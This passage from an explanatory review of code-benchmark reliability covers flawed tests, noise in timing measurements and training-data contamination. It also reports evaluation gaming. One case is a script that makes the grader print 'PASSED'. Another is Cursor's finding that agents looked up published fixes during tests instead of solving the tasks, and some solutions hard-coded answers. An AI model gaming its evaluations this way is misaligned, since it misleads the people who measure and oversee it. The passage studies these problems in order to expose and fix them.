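The two kinds of error can offset each other in the total score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly. If the tests accept 15 of its 40 wrong answers and reject 12 of its 60 right ones, it scores 60 + 15 − 12 = 63. The score is only three points too high, although 27 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

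### Finding wrong code that passes

HumanEval checks each function with about eight tests, so a mistake that affects only unusual inputs can easily go unnoticed. Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus to generate more inputs automatically:

1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and ask for others that are likely to reveal mistakes.
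2. Make many small changes to those inputs without changing their types, such as altering a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Run the reference solution on each new input and store its output as the expected answer.

An input such as `[-5, -2]` would expose the faulty version of `largest` that starts from zero. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. The largest drop in models' pass@k scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the new ones.

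Adding tests to a benchmark helps only if the tests run. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) reports that some tests in benchmarks for quantum programs never run.

EvalPlus creates its inputs before seeing any model's answer. That works well for short functions, but an agent editing a large program can make mistakes that nobody would think to test for in advance. Yao and colleagues therefore designed TestJack to examine each passing solution and write tests for its likely weaknesses:

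1. An AI agent prepares three copies of the project: one with the solution being checked, one with the reference solution and one with no changes.
2. It lists the requirements in the task's instructions and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It looks for faults in the solution, such as hard-coded answers or code that the official tests never run.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must fail on the solution and pass on the reference solution.
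5. A second agent discards the test if the instructions don't require the behavior it checks.

TestJack checks each test against the reference solution to guard against mistaken expectations, and against the instructions to avoid rejecting a solution merely because it differs from the reference. It rejects the solution if at least one valid test remains after these checks.

One task was to let programmers assign values to a list in steps or in reverse order. The statement `a[::-1] = a` should turn `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 2, 1]`. But one solution wrote to the list while still reading from it. It would put 1 in the last place, overwriting the 3 before copying it, and end with `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests missed this because they always took the new values from a separate list.

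Another task required a compressed file to be smaller than an earlier one. One solution cut bytes off the end of the file, so no program could decompress it. The solution passed because the official test compared only the file sizes.

Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected by TestJack | Score before | Score after |
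|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the rejections. Without it, TestJack rejected 18.6% of the passing solutions. DeepSWE's builders wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, so careful test writing doesn't solve the problem by itself. The benchmarks' rows can't be compared directly, because the solutions came from different sets of models.

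### How stronger tests can reject right code

Auditing every solution is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few solutions to each task and running the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, this method caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had found faulty, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit had found only 49.2% of the solutions that this method rejected to be faulty.

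Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear instructions. A test may check a behavior that the instructions only hint at. The cheaper method then applies that test to every solution without rechecking whether the requirement is fair.

SWE-ABS, an earlier system, has a similar problem. It strengthens a benchmark's tests in advance and takes the expected behavior from the reference solution, so its tests can require details such as the exact wording of an error message. The full audit confirmed 50.4% of its rejections, and SWE-ABS found only 9.9% of the faulty solutions.

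The estimated amount of wrong code that passes depends on who checks it and how. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, report that SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of the accepted solutions from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. TestJack's figure for the same benchmark was 7.6%, though for a different model's solutions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix can fail even if it solves the reported problem. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks with this flaw. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 remained.

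Many unfair tests survived this review. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests require a particular implementation and reject other correct ones.
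- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests check features that the task description doesn't mention.
- **Other problems (5.1%).**

The clearest example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagram-drawing program show the types that programmers write next to a function's arguments. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. If an agent gives its helper another name, or doesn't need one, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

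The tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, check more than the task describes. The original pull request fixed three problems in one function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Adding the missing details to the instructions can reveal part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes hints that supply the names the tests expect from hints that give away how the reference solution works. For pylint, stating the name `get_annotation` would make the test fairer but would also suggest how to organize the fix.

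The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are a common reason for failure. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. Some of the 362 tasks it did not audit probably have flaws as well, but o3 solved those 362 consistently, so their tests can't reject every reasonable solution.

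### Checking all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu later screened the whole benchmark with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read each task's description and tests, but not the reference solution, and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The researchers flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail.

The method's accuracy estimates come from 206 tasks that earlier reviews and results had identified as clearly unfair or clearly fine. The method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fine ones. It then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. Its accuracy on less clear-cut tasks is unknown.

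In one flagged task, a Django date selector crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The issue requires only that the crash stop, but the test passes only if the program returns the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the program already does for other invalid dates, would be reasonable but would fail the test.

The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore collected 2,186 solutions to the flagged tasks, all of which kept the project's existing features working and failed only the new tests. Claude then loosened the parts of those tests that the description didn't support. Each loosened set still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept the reference solution.

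With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed solutions passed. Loosening any test lets more code through, so the researchers also had Claude loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Only 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks then passed, and most of those that passed came from five tasks. The gap suggests that many of the original rejections were unfair.

Some solutions that passed may still be wrong. In one task, the loosened test accepted any absolute file path containing "pylint", including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. Claude helped to flag the tasks and to loosen their tests, so a misreading of a task could have affected both steps.

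### The same flaws in SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Many of the tasks require changes to several files, and people wrote the task descriptions for the benchmark. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

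The audit began with an automatic filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside the working project and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which raised the count to 249, or 34.1%.

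OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main categories:

- **Overly strict tests** require implementation details that the instructions leave open.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a model can't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete solutions pass.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or direct the model toward the wrong behavior.

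In one case, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

The 30% estimate includes errors in both directions, because low-coverage tests raise scores while the other flaws usually lower them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The estimate could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

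A model can still pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version released in October, is the closest thing to a reply from the benchmark's makers. Jeff Da also worked on the original. The team cites OpenAI's estimate but changed far more tasks after its own review. It repaired 391 and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

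That figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the original verdicts were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. In 141 tasks the main problem was an unstated requirement, in 15 it was a contradiction between the instructions and the tests, and in 34 it was tests that checked too little or the wrong things.

When a test required an unstated behavior, engineers usually added that behavior to the instructions. If the test accepted only the reference solution's implementation, they removed the task. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then tried to solve the task from the edited instructions. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

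The team also found a way to pass without writing a solution. The original grader ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used. A script could replace the Python program there with one that printed "PASSED", and the grader would count the task as solved. The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment before testing them.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. This suggests that flawed tasks caused many of the leading models' failures on the old version, but clearer instructions may also have made the tasks easier. The weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, so repaired tasks can still distinguish between models if they are difficult enough.

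### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

A benchmark can give inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly. Let t be the share of tasks that a model really solves, a the share on which the tests accept its wrong code, and r the share on which they reject its right code. Its score is t + a − r, so the gap between models A and B is

(t_A − t_B) + (a_A − a_B) − (r_A − r_B).

If the errors affect both models equally, the gap between their scores is still correct. But unfair tests often lower a better model's score more, because it writes more correct code for them to reject. Suppose one model correctly solves 90% of tasks and another solves 40%, and the tests reject a fifth of each model's correct solutions and accept no wrong ones. The models then score 72% and 32%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, but the order stays the same.

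In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents. People and language models had checked the tasks before release, but the researchers still found defects in 28. In 57% of those, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one task was to make a database query faster, but its test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte the same, which wasn't in the instructions. Other tasks had broken because outside software or websites had changed, or because the environment had too little memory or disk space.

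The researchers ran 19 agents on both the old and the repaired versions. The rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The scores changed more. The line that best fits the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

so an agent with 60% on the old version would typically get about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the line predicts and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them gave little help to agents that rarely solved hard tasks.

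The old version was therefore good enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank agents with similar scores. Rankings at the top of SWE-bench Verified are especially sensitive to how strict the tests are. When Aggarwal and Hu counted every solution that passed the loosened tests as correct, each of the top 30 submissions gained between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them changed rank, some by as many as ten places. These gains are upper limits, because some of the extra solutions are probably wrong. But gains that differ by up to 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, could easily reverse a small lead.

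### Measuring speed

Time limits can change a verdict even when a benchmark isn't meant to measure speed. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. GPT-5.4's score differed by 20 points depending on its harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time, so much of the difference under the usual limit had reflected how quickly the agents worked.

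In benchmarks where the task is to make code faster, the main result is running time. This makes grading less certain, because the same program's running time varies slightly between runs, depending on what else the computer is doing.

Two studies from July 2026 tested whether these benchmarks can detect the improvements they are supposed to measure. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,538 small Python tasks from four benchmarks, each with an ordinary solution and an optimized one. When the researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, only 94 of the optimized solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster. Some of those results could be due to chance, since a significance test at the 5% level can find a difference in up to 5% of comparisons between equally fast programs.

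To find out why, they read 308 of the tasks with no significant difference. In 99 of them, the "optimized" version contained no meaningful improvement. One of these versions just checked the same conditions in a different order. The other 209 had changes that could make the program faster, but the tests didn't exercise them enough. For example, replacing a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes n² saves only 48 steps when n is 4, but 999 million when n is 1,000.

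The researchers then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 of the tasks. In about a quarter of these tasks, the new tests showed that the supposedly faster solution was significantly faster. Better inputs therefore help, but most of the solutions still showed no reliable advantage.

Benchmarks based on whole projects have similar problems. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran 740 reference solutions from three benchmarks, three times on each of four types of cloud computer. They then checked whether each solution still met its benchmark's standard for a real improvement.

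| Benchmark | Tasks | Met the standard in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf's timings were slightly steadier than those of GSO and SWE-fficiency, with the result for a typical task varying by 1.41 percentage points between runs. But its typical reference solution saved almost no time, so even this small variation could make the solution look slower than the original program. Most improvements in GSO and SWE-fficiency were too large for such variation to hide, although many GSO tasks still did not meet that benchmark's stricter standard in every run.

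Even with reliable timings, benchmark builders have to decide how to combine them into one score. GSO and SWE-fficiency put different models ahead in 9 of 28 comparisons between the same eight submissions, partly because SWE-fficiency heavily penalizes very slow results. Each submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score. When researchers limited the penalty for slow results, six of the eight submissions changed rank.

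## Has the model already seen the answers?

A language model's general training data includes so much public code that it probably contains some of the answers to most well-known public benchmarks. Researchers usually don't know how much this raises the model's score. In a small controlled experiment, the effect was modest for most tasks, but leading models can reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. AI agents can also look up a published fix during the test, which raises scores in much the same way but needs a different remedy.

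### Why the benchmark's own split is not enough

A benchmark's split has no effect on a model's general training data, so even a split by project and date, with every duplicate removed, can't guarantee that a test item is new to the model.

Executable benchmarks can also leak. HumanEval's problems were new when OpenAI published them in 2021. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton et al., 2024) reports the results of searching GitHub for the text of each problem. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were copies of the entire dataset.

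Answers can also reach a model indirectly. Developers often train models on problems and solutions that another model generated, and some of these closely resemble benchmark items. When outsiders test a model through a company's online service, the company may keep their questions and use them to train the next model.

### Training with and without the overlap

The cleanest way to measure contamination is to train the same model twice, once with the benchmark's test items and once without. This is too expensive for a large model, but Hernández López, Chen and colleagues did it with small ones in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024).

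They started from CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million code fragments that CodeBERT's developers, among others, used for pretraining. With Allamanis's duplicate detector, they compared its Java and Python fragments with five datasets for particular tasks. In three of these, between 14% and 23% of the items had a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet. In the other two, one of which was BigCloneBench, the figure was below 5%. The experiment then had four steps:

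1. Take 100,000 fragments from CodeSearchNet as a shared base.
2. Make a "leaky" training set by adding about 29,000 fragments that overlap with the task datasets, and a clean one by adding 29,000 that don't. Keep the mix of languages the same.
3. Pretrain one model from scratch on each set.
4. Train both models further on the same task data, then compare them only on the test items that overlap with CodeSearchNet.

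The researchers repeated the last step ten times with different random seeds. They also tried three kinds of further training. One changes all of the model's parameters. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Prefix tuning leaves the model as it is and learns extra inputs for each layer.

The table shows how many points higher the leaky model scored. The first three tasks use BLEU. Code search is scored out of 100, with more credit the higher the right fragment ranks in the results.

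| Task | All parameters | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Describing Python functions | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Describing Java methods | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Finding Python code | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The leaky model did better in all 12 comparisons, although the two smallest differences could be due to chance. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that changing all the parameters overwrites some of what the model has memorized, while the lighter methods preserve it.

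Some of the memorized text was easy to recognize. When the leaky model described a Java method that reads one character, it added advice for programmers who write subclasses. Nothing in the method's code suggests that advice, but the original comment contained it almost word for word.

The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller than the effect shown in the table, because most test items don't overlap. In the translation dataset, 22.4% of the test items do, so a gain of 11.25 points on those would add roughly 0.224 × 11.25 = 2.5 points to the total. For the Java descriptions, with 13.6% overlap and all parameters trained, the gain is about 0.17 points.

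These sizes don't apply directly to commercial models. The overlapping fragments made up more than a fifth of the leaky training set, and the model trained on them 20 times. In a large model's training data, a test item is one among billions, but it may appear dozens of times, and the model has far more capacity to memorize it.

### Searching 83 benchmarks for leaks

If a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it directly. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) did this for StarCoder, an open code model trained on public GitHub files. The researchers compared 83 benchmarks with StarCoder's 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files, using MinHash, the fast approximation described earlier. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs with a similarity above 0.7. Two people then checked each pair, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,950 as real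 duplicates.

The average share of leaked items was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Individual benchmarks varied far more:

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Bug fixing | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Bug fixing | 501 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing functions | 164 | 1.8% |
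| Defects4J | Bug fixing | 483 | 0.4% |
| Devign | Vulnerability detection | 2,730 | 0.3% |

QuixBugs leaked completely because someone uploaded a copy to GitHub, and StarCoder's training data included that copy. Almost all of BigCloneBench's leaked items came from a single repository. Other benchmarks take their problems from coding websites such as LeetCode, whose users post solutions on GitHub.

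The averages weight every benchmark equally, whatever its size, so the 40 items in QuixBugs account for more than half of the Python figure. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%. The paper also lists a leakage rate of 10.8% for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, but the 108 leaked problems it reports are 1.1% of the set.

Zhou and colleagues then used APPS to measure the effect on scores. With one attempt per problem, the seven-billion-parameter StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems and 0.9% of the others. The rate was 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems, but there were few of them, so the 4.4% comes from a handful of successes. The leaked problems may also have been easier, since people had posted solutions to them. Even if all 108 leaked problems were among the 5,000 test problems, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to StarCoder's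 total score.

Other methods give very different rates for the same benchmarks. Matton and colleagues cite a study that used a plagiarism detector and found 18.9% of HumanEval in The Stack, the larger collection from which StarCoder's training data comes. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Zhou and colleagues found a leakage rate of 0.4%, while *MHPP* (2024) reports that a different detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test problems. Some of the gap comes from the data itself, because StarCoder's developers had removed recognized copies of both benchmarks from its training data. Each rate depends on the model's training data and the definition of a copy, so it shouldn't be quoted as a property of the benchmark.

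The cleaned benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues released contain no item known to be in StarCoder's data, but another model may have trained on the remaining items.

### Signs of memory in a model's behavior

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of memorization in a model's behavior. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) combined three checks in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*.

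The first check is whether The Stack contains the projects a benchmark came from. It includes 80% of the repositories behind Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs first released in 2014. This is consistent with the 0.4% leakage that Zhou and colleagues found, because a training set can include a project without including the particular fix. The check also can't show whether the model has memorized anything from those projects.

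The second check measures how much probability the model assigns to the text of the repaired file. The researchers record the probability p that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The average of −log p is called the negative log-likelihood, or loss. A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, and a loss of 0.85 means 43%.

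In the third check, the model is given part of a file and has to write the next five tokens exactly. The table compares codegen-multi, a code model from 2022, with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023, and the "new code" comes from projects published on GitHub in 2024.

| Model | Measure | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi | Loss | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
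| | Five tokens correct | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Loss | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| | Five tokens correct | 51% | 45% | 41% |

codegen-multi clearly knows Defects4J. Given the start of one repaired function, it wrote the next 12 lines exactly as in the reference solution, comments included. Llama 3.1 shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

Low loss can have causes other than leakage. Routine code is easy to predict, and well-known projects follow familiar conventions. A repaired file is also nearly identical to the broken one, so a model that saw only the broken version in training will still predict most of the repaired version well. Zhou and colleagues tested a loss-based measure on 1,300 individual benchmark items, half of them leaked. Among the items most predictable to StarCoder, usually only 40% to 50% were leaked, about the same share as in a random sample.

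Both results can be right. Ramos and colleagues compared averages over whole benchmarks, and repeated exposure to Defects4J seems to have had a detectable effect on those averages. For a single item, the loss probably depends much more on how ordinary the code is than on whether the model has seen it.

Exact completion of a passage is stronger evidence that the model has seen it, especially if the passage is long and has unusual comments, but a failure to complete it proves little. In one case, Llama 3.1 wrote the right code but put a line break in a different place, so its five-token completion counted as wrong. A model may also remember the idea of a fix without being able to reproduce its text.

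### What leading models remember about SWE-bench

OpenAI looked for this kind of recall in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 prompted three other models to try to elicit details that it hadn't given them. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach after each one. A second model rated how much the answers revealed, and another check excluded cases where GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

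All three models could reproduce something specific:

- GPT-5.2 received a few words from a task description and produced the exact condition that the developers had added, in the right method.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

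Such memories help most when the tests require a name that the task description doesn't mention, as in the pylint task described earlier. One Django task requires a new option called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The task uses an earlier version of Django, so a developer at the time could only have guessed the name.

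GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memory explained all of them, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 to memory, and a model might guess some of the names.

The recall tests don't show how much contamination raised the total score. OpenAI published neither the share of tasks that each model could recall nor a score without those tasks. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the increase is

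share of tasks recalled × (success rate with memory − success rate without it).

Suppose a model remembers 40% of the tasks but would have solved 90% of those anyway. Memory then adds at most 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The fix that GPT-5.2 recalled was a two-line check that a capable model could easily have written without remembering it. But if the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, the success rate without memory may be close to zero, and nearly every remembered task adds to the score.

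When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro in the same way, it found some contamination, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. This was one reason OpenAI briefly recommended the benchmark.

### Looking up the fix during the test

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to look it up. The repairs behind SWE-bench tasks are public, so an agent may find them on the web or in the project's later history if the test environment doesn't block access. The study of security repairs described earlier reported a few such cases.

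Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor closed off the project history and most web access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

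The 14-point drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63% figure. Successful attempts with a retrieved fix made up about 0.63 × 87.1% = 55% of all tasks. If closing access affected only those tasks, the model still solved roughly three quarters of them without the fix. Some of the drop could also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Lookup can exaggerate progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with normal access and by 6.0 points with restricted access, both at their highest effort settings. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 with normal access but fell behind it with restricted access. Restricting access lowered the scores of most GPT models in the comparison by only one to four points.

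The size of the effect depends on the setup. Agents searched for answers more often when Cursor's instructions told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used old copies of the test environments, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history from theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same weakness in agent setups without safeguards.

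Blocking internet access during a test stops a model from looking up answers but doesn't remove what it learned in training. A task newer than the model's training data can't have been memorized, but its fix may already be online by the time of the test.

### Newer tasks and private code

The most common remedy is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding new interview-style programming problems, so researchers can test each model on recent ones. Zhou and colleagues found none of LiveCodeBench's problems in StarCoder's data, which ends in 2022. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT did up to five times worse on LeetCode problems published after January 2022. The newer problems could have been harder, so even a large drop at the cutoff does not prove contamination.

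A model may have seen a benchmark's code even if the benchmark was released after the model. SWE-bench came out in 2023, yet Ramos and colleagues found that codegen-multi, from 2022, had unusually low loss on the benchmark's repaired files. The projects are older than the benchmark, and some of the fixes date from 2017. The bugs in GitBug-Java are newer, but between 39% and 61% of its projects are in The Stack, depending on the version of The Stack.

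In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues compared how models performed on 100 recent, publicly recorded Java vulnerabilities and on 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program whose source code is not public. The models received the files that developers had changed to fix each vulnerability and had to name the methods that needed repair. Naming one correct method was enough. The table gives F1 scores.

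| Model | Public, before 2023 (81) | Public, 2023 or later (19) | Private (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

All five models scored lower on the newer public vulnerabilities, but the difference in F1 was statistically significant only for o3-mini. Dozono and colleagues reasonably call this result inconclusive. With 19 items, a model that finds 58% of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only a very large difference could be detected.

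The dates also don't separate seen from unseen code very well. The models' training data ended between October 2023 and October 2024, and only one of the 19 vulnerabilities had a public record from 2024, so the training data could include reports and fixes for many of the "new" ones. In other cases, the vulnerable code may have been public for years before anyone reported the flaw. The experiment neither confirms a contamination effect nor rules one out.

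The drop on private code was larger and clearer. Average precision fell from 56% on all the public vulnerabilities to 34%, and the fall was significant for four of the five models. The models are very unlikely to have trained on this code, because commercial developers don't publish it. But all 35 private vulnerabilities come from one program, whose flaws may be harder to find. The mix of flaws also differs, with access-control problems making up 71% of the private set and 46% of the public one. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private set's ten injection flaws than on the public set's injection flaws.

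The 20-point F1 gap therefore reflects both contamination and other differences between the two sets. Whatever caused the gap, the lower score is more relevant to a company that wants to use a model on its own code.

### New, rewritten and secret tasks

Researchers can also write new tasks by hand. Matton and colleagues had experienced programmers create 161 Python problems, called LBPP, and checked that none was easy to find online. GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval but 63% of LBPP. This drop doesn't measure contamination, because the programmers had to write problems that a strong model couldn't solve.

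Matton and colleagues also added a popular set of 110,000 machine-generated exercises to one model's training. Its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its LBPP score didn't change. Many of the exercises closely resemble HumanEval problems. The model may have memorized answers or just had practice with easy problems. The researchers expect LBPP to leak eventually too, because they published it.

Rewriting existing programs takes less work. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, changed the text of buggy Java functions without changing what they do, for example by replacing names with synonyms or turning one kind of loop into another. A model that can work out the bug from the code should still be able to fix it, but the changes may cause a model to fail if it relies on having memorized the original text.

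For each version of each bug, every model received ten separate prompts. Success rates on Defects4J fell for all seven models, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. Three of the models also worked on GitBug-Java:

| Model | Defects4J, original → rewritten | GitBug-Java, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% | 68.1% → 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% | 50.6% → 52.4% |
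| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% → 51.4% | 55.3% → 46.7% |

The two larger models' performance dropped only on the older benchmark, which is consistent with memorization. Among the open models, the drop also tended to be larger on bugs whose original files had especially low loss.

However, the comparison includes only bugs that a model fixed at least once in their original form, and this rule can produce a drop by itself. Suppose a model fixes a bug 10% of the time. It has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and when it does, its average success rate in those attempts is 15%. In ten new attempts on the unchanged program, the average returns to 10%. This could explain much of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1%.

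GitBug-Java follows the same rule, so the effect is probably small for Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. But they solved only 37 and 17 of its bugs, too few for a precise comparison. Rewriting can also make code less natural and harder to read. If it does, a drop would show that the model is fragile, not that it remembers the original.

The strongest protection is to keep the tasks secret. OpenAI now favors privately written tasks, and Cursor prefers benchmarks built from code that isn't public. This protection lasts only if the companies whose models are tested don't train on the questions they receive. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from examining a model's mistakes or checking whether the tests are fair. Models learned the tasks and solutions in SWE-bench Verified because these were public, but that also allowed researchers to find the faulty tests.

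## When is a static benchmark still the right choice, and how should it be checked?

A static benchmark is the better choice when running code can't show whether an answer is correct, or when nobody can run most of the code. Executable benchmarks cover only projects that someone has built and that have usable tests. Few projects meet both conditions, and those that do are not typical.

### How few changes become tasks

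*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) turned GitHub pull requests into executable tasks in 20 programming languages, using much the same method as SWE-bench, and reports how many were left after each stage.

| Stage | Pull requests | Projects |
|---|---|---|
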